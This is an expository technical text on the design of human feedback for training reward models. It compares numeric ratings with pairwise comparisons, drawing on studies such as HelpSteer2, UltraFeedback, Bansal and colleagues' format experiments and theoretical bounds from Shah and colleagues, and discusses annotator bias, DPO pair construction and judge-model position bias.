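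If annotators rate several qualities, the reward model's final layer has one output for each, and training minimises the squared errors together. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number. For a later dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model with five outputs and combined three of them:

$$0.65\times\text{helpfulness}+0.8\times\text{correctness}+0.45\times\text{coherence}$$

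On a scale of 0 to 4, predicted ratings of 3, 4 and 4 would give response A a reward of 6.95, and predicted ratings of 1, 1 and 4 would give response B a reward of 3.25.

Wang and colleagues see another advantage in regression. A Bradley–Terry reward can contain a different offset for every prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. They say this makes alignment harder. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such an offset doesn't change which policy is best, so if regression does have an advantage here, it is probably steadier training.

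### Early agents trained on live scores

Researchers trained agents on human scores long before they applied the idea to language models. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, a person watches an agent and scores its behaviour as it acts. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the scores as −1, 0 or +1. The agent learns to predict the score for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest predicted score. People react with a delay, so TAMER also has to match each score to the earlier action it refers to.

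*Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced TAMER's simple linear predictor with a neural network and taught agents to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Nine trainers each scored an agent's play for 15 minutes, and six of the agents learned to play better than their trainers.

People can't score every action when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on a small amount of feedback in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They asked people to compare video clips lasting one or two seconds, mainly because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. They report this from experience and give no measurements.

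"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested how the feedback format affected training. In place of comparisons, the researchers gave the reward model the exact reward for each clip and fitted it by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. The exact rewards came from a program, so this test doesn't show how well people give scores. The robot result may also not apply to ratings of text, since a scale of 1 to 5 keeps the numbers within a narrow range.

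### Why ratings are hard to compare

Annotators can agree on which responses are better but still use different parts of the scale. In *Building from Scratch* (2025), five people rated legal translations on five qualities. Their rankings agreed somewhat, but agreement on the actual scores was only 0.015 to 0.144, where 1 is perfect.

Differences in annotators' strictness matter most when different people rate different responses. Suppose a lenient annotator would give response A a 5 and B a 4, while a strict one would give them a 3 and a 2. If the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one only B, B gets the higher rating, 4 to 3, although both people prefer A. A comparison avoids this error because the same person judges both responses.

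Scores also bunch near the top of the scale. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) asked people to rate summaries for repetition from 1 to 7, and most of the ratings were 7. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that recent large models consistently get near-perfect scores from a judge model. Once most responses get the top score, the ratings can't distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

A short scale makes ties unavoidable. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that if people rate 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. In HelpSteer2, about 29% of the training pairs had identical helpfulness ratings. A regression reward model can still learn from both responses in a tie, unlike the original DPO.

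The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Suppose an annotator values the five grades at 0, 4, 6, 7 and 8, because the largest improvement is from a harmful response to a poor one. Model X's two responses get a 2 and a 3, and Model Y's get a 1 and a 5. Y has the higher average rating, 3 against 2.5, but X has the higher average value, 5 against 4. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) shows in general that averaging ratings can reverse the true preference between two systems. RLHF has the same weakness when it uses ratings, because its objective contains an average reward.

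Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to average ratings as if the steps between them were equal. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) cites several who consider averaging such scales perfectly appropriate, and *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) still treats the steps as equal. The assumption is probably harmless when one model is better on nearly every prompt. It is riskier when one model is consistent and the other alternates between excellent and terrible responses, as in the example.

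Finally, an annotator's standards may drift. Someone who has read a hundred excellent responses may give a 3 to a response they would have given a 4 at the start. The evidence is indirect. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites significant differences between older ratings and new ones collected for better models. Ratings can be quite stable over shorter periods. When annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of the same two responses again, their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and never by more than one point.

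### What the remedies achieve

One remedy is a written rubric that defines each grade. It helps give annotators a common standard, but they still have to decide where one grade ends and the next begins. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people applied the same rubric to a model's responses. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 with five levels and 0.68 when the researchers merged these into two. Pilot participants in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the researchers used three levels. Fewer grades can make annotators more consistent, but they also produce more ties.

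Developers can also normalise the ratings by annotator. They subtract each person's average rating and divide by that person's standard deviation:

$$z=\frac{s-\mu_{\text{annotator}}}{\sigma_{\text{annotator}}}$$

If the lenient annotator's ratings average 4.5 and the strict annotator's average 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, then after normalisation the strict annotator's 3 for response A becomes +1 and the lenient annotator's 4 for B becomes −1, so A now correctly scores higher than B. *QoNext* (2025) normalised 15,768 ratings of model responses in this way, with participants rating 54 responses in each session.

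Normalising assumes that everyone rates responses of similar quality. An annotator who gets a poor batch will look strict, and the correction will make those responses seem better than they are. Normalising can also remove real judgements. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) keeps its raw scores because a participant who never rates an event as 100% likely may believe that none of the events is certain. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* notes that normalising doesn't fix unequal steps between grades either. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends ordinal regression for this kind of data. An ordinal regression model typically estimates a hidden quality and the thresholds between grades, so the steps can have different sizes.

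Collecting several ratings for each response reduces random error. In *Building from Scratch*, averaging five annotators raised agreement on one quality, coverage, from 0.061 to 0.244. Reaching 0.8 would take about 60 annotators by a standard formula for combining raters, so adding annotators is an expensive way to fix differences in how they use the scale.

Averages over many responses are much more stable than individual ratings. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, annotators' agreement on individual ratings was only 0.22 to 0.27, but the reliability of the scores for whole summarisation systems was 0.95 to 0.96. A reward model may benefit in the same way, since it learns from many similar responses. But a small difference between two averages may not reflect a real difference in quality. Three ratings from 1 to 5 can have 13 different averages, and *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation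 Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) used comparisons to check whether these matched real differences. The five original grades did, but the eight averages between them added no reliable distinctions.

### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

Both HelpSteer datasets contain ratings from 0 to 4 for five qualities. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means including the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means being clear and consistent. Complexity is the level of expertise a response reflects, and verbosity is how much detail it includes. A high score for complexity or verbosity isn't necessarily good.

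| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Responses generated per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Annotators in total | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Annotators per response | 1 | At least 3 |
| Average helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| Average correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Average coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Average complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Average verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 |

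The average helpfulness rating hardly rose from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, although stronger models wrote many of the newer responses. Higher standards among raters could explain this, but the prompts also changed, from mostly business tasks to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which gives ratings some of the benefits of a comparison. Wang and colleagues found that this made the scores better calibrated. When the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more rated the response, and the developers kept the three closest ratings. They also clarified the guidelines and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a measure where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones. It rose to 0.791 after they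 dropped about another 10% of the samples, where annotators still differed by more than 2 points.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because removing ratings that disagree always raises agreement. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations, some of which probably reflected real differences of opinion. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428, perhaps because nearly every response scored close to 4 and the few differences were mostly noise.

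A reward model based on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra information in ratings. But the same base model scored only 66.1% when trained on HelpSteer, whose responses are rated on the same five attributes, and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's comparisons. Better annotation and newer responses must therefore explain much of the result. Matched tests, in which people both rate and compare the same responses, are better evidence about the effect of the format.

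### Turning ratings into pairs for DPO

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from a judge model, GPT-4. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 then rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed written standards and gave a reason for each score. Separately, it wrote a critique and gave an overall score for each response.

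Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on the average of the four quality scores. They formed 340,025 pairs from the four responses to each prompt, nearly 90% of the 383,802 possible pairs. They used the difference in scores as a margin in the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2.

The version developers commonly use for DPO keeps far less. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces it to the developers of Zephyr, an open model from 2023. They took the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. This left about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

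If the four responses to a prompt score 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5, the one scoring 4.5 becomes the chosen response, and each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one.

| What the ratings contain | What the DPO pair keeps |
|---|---|
| Four responses | Two |
| Six ordered pairs | One |
| A gap of 0.5, 1.5 or 3.0 | The same label in all three cases |
| The level of each score | Nothing: 2.0 against 1.0 would give the same label |
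| Separate scores for four qualities | Nothing |

Across the whole dataset, just over a million quality scores become about 63,000 labels, and half of the responses are dropped. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* gives an example of a pair in which the chosen response, "OK.", scored 10 and the rejected one scored 2. Original DPO treats this pair the same way as the tied pair about Ninette de Valois.

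The choice of score also matters. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the conversion as using the overall score, which GPT-4 gave to each response separately. The scores for individual qualities can favor the other response. *MAPES* (2026) started from 43,080 pairs in which the chosen response was better overall, but the chosen response scored higher on at least one of the four qualities in only 37,663 of them. In about one pair in eight, it didn't score higher on any quality. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model trained with overall scores predicted human choices about as well as one trained with quality scores on three datasets, but was 3.2 points less accurate on a fourth. They suggest that rating separate qualities is more precise, or that showing GPT-4 all four responses together kept its quality ratings consistent.

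Developers can choose the rejected response more carefully. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that using a response about two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one worked better than using the worst response, and that pairs with small score gaps trained the model poorly. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared three sets of 5,000 pairs with different gaps. On one measure of instruction-following, the model scored 80.9 after training on gaps of 1, 82.9 on gaps of 2 and 83.2 on gaps of 3 or more, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the closest pairs.

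The pairs can be useful even after losing so much information. Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 ratings to train the same fine-tuned model in two ways. For DPO, they kept the more helpful response in each pair as the chosen one and dropped ties, which left 7,221 pairs. For PPO, they used the regression reward model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 32.9 | 39.6 | 60.3 |
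| DPO on converted pairs | 30.7 | 41.8 | 63.2 |
| PPO with regression reward model | 33.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 |

The differences on the first two tests are within or close to the margins of error. PPO did clearly worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the test uses multiple-choice questions, which were rare among the PPO prompts. The results therefore don't show that keeping the full ratings led to a better policy.

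### Fitting DPO to the difference in scores

A DPO-style loss can use the size of the gap as well as its direction. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, one simple version is

$$\mathcal{L}=\big(\Delta-\eta\,(s_c-s_r)\big)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the two implicit rewards and $\eta$ converts rating points into units of reward. Cardinal DPO has the same form but uses stated payments. In the egg example, the scores differ by 2, so an $\eta$ of 0.5 sets a target gap of 1. At the earlier gap of 0.3, the loss is 0.49 and training widens the gap. For scores of 4.5 and 4.0, the target would be only 0.25, so training would narrow the gap slightly. A tie has a target of zero, so developers don't have to discard it.

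The choice of $\eta$ has a large effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 1 requires the odds of writing A instead of B to be about 22,000 times as high as in the reference model. With an $\eta$ of 0.05, they need to be only 2.7 times as high.

Several methods use this idea with different targets. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) takes the target gap from a separate reward model and allows distance measures other than squared error. *iREPO* (2024) estimates the probability that one response would beat the other and uses its log-odds as the target, so 88% gives a target of about 2. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) discusses using the difference between a judge model's scores, or estimating the gap from how similar the two responses are. In UltraFeedback, similar responses tended to have closer scores, but with a lot of variation.

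Using the difference also corrects for some annotators being stricter than others, as long as the same annotator rates both responses. A strict annotator's 3 and 2 give the same target as a lenient annotator's 5 and 4. But an annotator who uses more of the scale might rate the same two responses 5 and 2, which would set a target three times as large.

Like ODPO's offset, this loss doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores. DRO can use the level of a single rating because it estimates a baseline for each prompt during training.

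## Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Developers who turn two ratings into a pair for DPO assume that an annotator who gave response A a 4 and response B a 2 would also have chosen A in a direct comparison. If this were always true, they would have little reason to collect comparisons, because ratings would give them the same preferences with more detail.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. In each task, some of the 100 participants answered questions with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then used the first group's numbers to work out which question that group would have picked in each pair.

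The table shows the share of wrong choices and the median time per participant. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their error is the share of choices on which participants disagreed.

| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, worked out from numbers | Time comparing | Time entering numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
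| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of a search result | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in every task. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that a ranking derived from scores is guaranteed to be at least as informative as one from direct comparisons only if both kinds of judgement contain the same kind of error, which they don't. For example, someone may not know how many miles apart two cities are but still know that another two are further apart.

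Comparisons had the smallest advantage when participants judged taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, the task closest to judging a model's response. The calculation also slightly favored comparisons, because it counted a tie between two numbers as half an error. Comparing was faster too, but participants who saw the questions in pairs may have had fewer answers to enter.

### How often the two formats disagree

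In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran a similar test on text. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 prompts. For 500 pairs of these responses, a group of 13 Mechanical Turk workers rated the responses individually from 1 to 7, and a separate group of 13 compared the two responses in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each response or pair. GPT-3.5 also rated and compared the responses in 42,000 pairs.

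The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58.0% of the pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. These figures come from the paper's tables, and they are swapped in its introduction.

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
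| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from pairs that tied in one format but not the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in only about one in seven of the pairs judged by people. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one in 66% of the pairs judged by people and 62% of those judged by GPT-3.5.

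Rounding may have created some of the ties in the ratings. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, two responses averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would both have received a 6. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, so small differences were common.

Ordinary noise could explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the comparisons, one worker agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the human ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Changing the format therefore seems to have made little more difference than changing the annotator. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the labels for each format combined three people's judgements and should have been steadier than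 one person's. In a fairer test, a second group of three would have repeated the comparisons.

Neither set of human labels was very informative. The two sets matched 40.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced ties and winners.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both responses in view and compared them with ratings of single responses. The two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, even though they used the same scale. This casts doubt on the idea that choosing a winner is fundamentally different from giving a number. Either seeing a second response changes how annotators judge the first, or the ratings were too noisy to repeat.

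The written explanations somewhat support the first possibility. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, and neither response contained a blank. The workers who rated the responses checked them against the instructions and gave the shorter one a 4 and the longer one a 2. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the longer one, and one of those two found the shorter one boring. This is only one example, but it shows how comparing two responses can draw attention to their differences and away from what they both get wrong.

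### Testing models in the format they learned from

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Annotators then judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared the responses, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time. Its win rate rose to 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one. Bansal and colleagues conclude that reward models do better when the evaluation uses the feedback format they were trained on.

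Human judgments support only half of this conclusion. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people compared responses, but the ratings-trained model led by only 0.7 points when people rated them. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to two points, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The pattern is much clearer with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The next table shows win rates against DaVinci-003 for smaller reward models based on RoBERTa-Large.

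| Reward model trained on | GPT-3.5 compares | GPT-3.5 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings turned into pairs | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Ratings, by regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |

The middle row helps separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Its model was trained on ratings converted into pairs, with the same loss as the comparison-trained model, but still did better when GPT-3.5 rated the responses. The labels themselves must therefore have differed. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied those labels, so a reward model could learn patterns specific to GPT-3.5's ratings and benefit from them when GPT-3.5 rated again.

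Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares responses, may therefore slightly favour models trained on comparisons, especially if the same judge model supplied the training labels.

### Asking the same annotators for both

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They released comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. Each annotator saw a prompt and two responses, rated both responses on the five HelpSteer2 qualities, then judged one to be slightly better, better or much better than the other and wrote a justification. Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid.

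The guidelines put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If only one response was correct, annotators had to rate it "much better" than the other. They would therefore have to give response A to the egg question that rating over response B, however friendly B is. If two responses seemed otherwise equal, annotators were to prefer the shorter one.

Three to five annotators compared each pair, recording their choices on a scale from −3 to 3. Their agreement was at first only 0.489, on the same measure as for the ratings. As with the ratings, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest choices and dropped pairs where these differed by more than 2 points. For example, choices of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be reduced to −1, 2 and 3, and the pair would be dropped because these differ by up to 4. This step removed 10% of the pairs and raised agreement to 0.843. They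 then dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which raised agreement to 0.878. This second step removed some pairs on which two of three annotators agreed, such as −1, −1 and 1. The 7,118 pairs that remained were about two-thirds of those in HelpSteer2.

The strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred a response, its rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases. When they slightly preferred one, the difference was most often one point.

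Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons can show finer differences than a five-point scale, which is plausible. But because the annotators couldn't declare a tie, some of these preferences could be chance. If three annotators each picked one response as "slightly better" at random, all three would pick the same one a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always pick the same response, and the filter would keep those three.

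A correlation is also a less strict measure than the one Bansal and colleagues used. By their count, about 20% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were ties in one format but not the other, compared with 45% of their own human-annotated pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two formats produced opposite winners.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The HelpSteer2 annotators gave both judgements in the same sitting, and someone who had just rated A two points higher than B was unlikely to say B was better. Their comparisons therefore show what an annotator can add to a rating, while Bansal and colleagues tested whether separate groups would reach the same result. The HelpSteer2 annotators also worked from detailed guidelines with a fixed order of priorities, whereas Bansal and colleagues asked workers to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with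 their own subjective judgement. Filtering removed many of HelpSteer2's least reliable labels. All the responses in Bansal and colleagues' study came from one small model, so the two in a pair were often of similar quality.

### Training reward models on both

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on this data, each starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows the models' scores on RewardBench. The margin and scaled losses both use the strength of each preference.

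| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information that annotators provided. The RewardBench scores of 93.0 and 92.7 support this, since the 0.3-point gap is smaller than the standard error of roughly half a point on the benchmark's 2,985 test pairs. But the two models' training data differed slightly. Regression could use ratings of nearly tied responses, while filtering had removed those pairs from the comparison data. The researchers also report, without giving figures, that turning the ratings into pairs produced weaker reward models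 in early tests.

The best model started as the regression model and was then trained on comparisons. The comparison training improved the score by 0.7 points with the scaled loss but gave no improvement with the plain or margin loss. Extrapolation, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they moved during the comparison training, added the last 0.4 points. The researchers tried many step sizes before choosing one, so this part of the gain is less certain.

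They then trained policies with DPO and with reinforcement learning, again starting from the same Llama model. DPO used the comparisons directly, while reinforcement learning used the best reward model, which had also been trained on ratings.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain loss | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin loss | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled loss | 41.0 | 52.9 |
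| PPO | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 57.6 | 85.0 |

This does not clearly show that RLHF makes better use of rich feedback, because reinforcement learning also trained on fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this can explain much of its advantage over ordinary DPO. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered even more. REINFORCE, a simpler method than PPO, compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. It used the same reward model and prompts as PPO but scored 26 points higher on Arena-Hard. Among the DPO runs, using the strength of preferences made almost no difference on either test.

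### Why the painting experts still needed ratings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and comparisons from the same people. Fifteen experts judged images of 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. The paintings fell into three categories of 50, each judged by five experts. The experts first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to illustrate the grades. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in that category and could declare ties.

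The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with Elo, a system from chess that raises an item's score when it wins and lowers it when it loses. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, to measure how similar the experts' rankings were. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of machine translation in which annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked errors in one.

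Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons but received only one rating for each quality, so the comparisons had more chance to average out mistakes. To allow for this, the researchers also used each expert's ratings to infer which painting the expert would have chosen in each of the 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of these inferred choices and 42.4% of the direct comparisons, so comparisons still produced more agreement when single judgements were considered.

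One likely reason is that the experts used the rating scale differently. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid most of these differences, though the experts also varied in how often they declared a tie, from never to about a quarter of the time.

But comparing took 108 hours in total, and rating took only 7. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. By a standard formula for combining raters, nine experts giving ratings would be roughly as reliable as five making comparisons, and they would need about 13 hours across the three categories. This estimate may be too optimistic because the formula assumes that experts disagree at random, but 13 hours is far less than 108.

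The comparisons couldn't replace the ratings completely, because they gave only an order within each category. The highest-ranked landscape might be excellent or merely the best of a mediocre group, and nobody had compared it with the figure paintings. Zhao and colleagues therefore chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on and used them as anchors. They pulled the Elo scores of these paintings towards their ratings and then converted every Elo score, $q$, to the five-point scale:

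$$\hat s=1+4\,\sigma(aq+b)$$

The anchors determine the constants $a$ and $b$. A painting with $aq+b=0$ gets a score of 3, and one with $aq+b=1.1$ gets a 4. The order of the paintings still comes mainly from the comparisons, and the ratings determine what each score means.

As a check, the researchers repeated the process with Davidson's model of ties instead of Elo. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without them. The anchors therefore made the results more stable, but the scores could still be wrong, since both methods used the same anchors.

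Reward models trained on comparisons also lack a fixed scale. Wang and colleagues' best model scored RewardBench responses between −33.5 and 2.65, while the regression model's predictions usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. In RLHF, it doesn't matter if the zero point differs between prompts. But developers who want to remove every response below a certain standard from a dataset need a scale with a fixed meaning, which ratings provide.

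### When comparing should beat scoring

Comparisons tend to contain fewer errors, but each gives only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues worked out how these two effects balance. Suppose there are $d$ responses with true scores that developers want to estimate, and they can afford $n$ judgements. If each rating is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, each response gets $n/d$ ratings. The expected squared error for one response is then

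$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, they used Thurstone's model, which resembles Bradley–Terry. The annotator perceives the difference between two scores with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and picks the response that seems better. With comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between two bounds:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\le\;\text{error}\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right]$$

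Here $B$ is the largest distance of any true score from the average, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

In both formats, doubling the number of judgements halves the error, so a bigger budget doesn't favour either one. Comparisons are better if their noise, $\sigma_o$, is low enough relative to the noise in ratings, $\sigma_c$, but the theorem doesn't give a practical threshold. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, the upper bound on the error from comparisons is at least $80\,d\sigma_o^2/n$. The theorem therefore guarantees that comparisons are better only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy. Comparisons may be better even with a much smaller difference in noise, because the upper and lower bounds are far apart, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose when noise is low.

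Very accurate comparisons can also be a problem, because as $\sigma_o$ falls towards zero, $\kappa$ falls much faster and the upper bound grows. Nearly unanimous choices cause the same difficulty in the Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem assumes that errors in ratings average out to zero, so it doesn't account for strict or lenient annotators. It also concerns a fixed set of items that people judge many times, while a reward model has to learn from responses that often have only one label. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise in each.

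*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows ratings to be biased. Better responses still get higher ratings on average, but the annotator may stretch or shrink the differences between them. In one example, true rewards range from 0 to 1, and a response with a reward of $r$ gets an average rating of $r^2$. The gap between rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 grows from 0.1 to 0.17, while the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 shrinks to 0.03. For a given amount of random error, telling the two poor responses apart would take about 11 times as many ratings as it would if ratings matched the true rewards on average.

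Ji and colleagues compare the policies developers could learn from a fixed dataset of ratings or comparisons. If the ratings are severely biased and the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy learned from comparisons has a better guarantee. But if the comparisons are as biased and noisy as the ratings, they have no provable advantage. Both results assume a limited set of prompts and responses and an algorithm that avoids responses with uncertain rewards.

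The theory therefore shows that comparisons are better if people make them more accurately than ratings, not that they are better in themselves. The difference in accuracy has to be measured for each task. Shah and colleagues found a large difference for distances between cities and hardly any for taglines.

### Judge models that score or compare

The order of two responses can bias a judge model's choice between them, but it can't affect the scores when the model sees one response at a time. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare every pair twice, once in each order, and instructed it to choose one response each time. If its choice changed, they recorded a tie. This happened in 47.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from a judge choosing at random. These ties therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 judged the responses equally good.

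Stronger judge models can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 research that put the position bias of judge models, including GPT-4 and Claude, between 25% and 75%. Their own human annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Even this small difference might exist partly because stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

Asking for each comparison in both orders reveals the problem but doubles the number of judgements. Bansal and colleagues spent $600 on 46,500 comparisons in both orders and $150 on 24,600 ratings, so a comparison cost about twice as much as a rating. The weakness of rating responses separately is that they often tie. GPT-3.5 gave both responses the same rating in 57.4% of pairs.

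Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read two responses together and name the better one. It scored 90.0 on RewardBench, while the regression model, which scores each response separately, scored 93.0. Training it to write an annotator's justification before naming the winner lowered its score to 88.1. The researchers suggest that comparing responses is harder because the model has to assess both and then weigh them against each other. They also suspect that the model learned the reasons for a choice better on its own than from the written justifications. They caution that a larger or more structured dataset could give a different result, because theirs had only about 6,600 tasks and free-form justifications.

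Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with paintings. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on its own judgements of paintings, without human labels. Before training, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. Training on its ratings of single paintings raised this to 0.557, and training on its comparisons, decided by majority vote, raised it to 0.628. But the model trained on comparisons gave nearly all the paintings similar, high scores.

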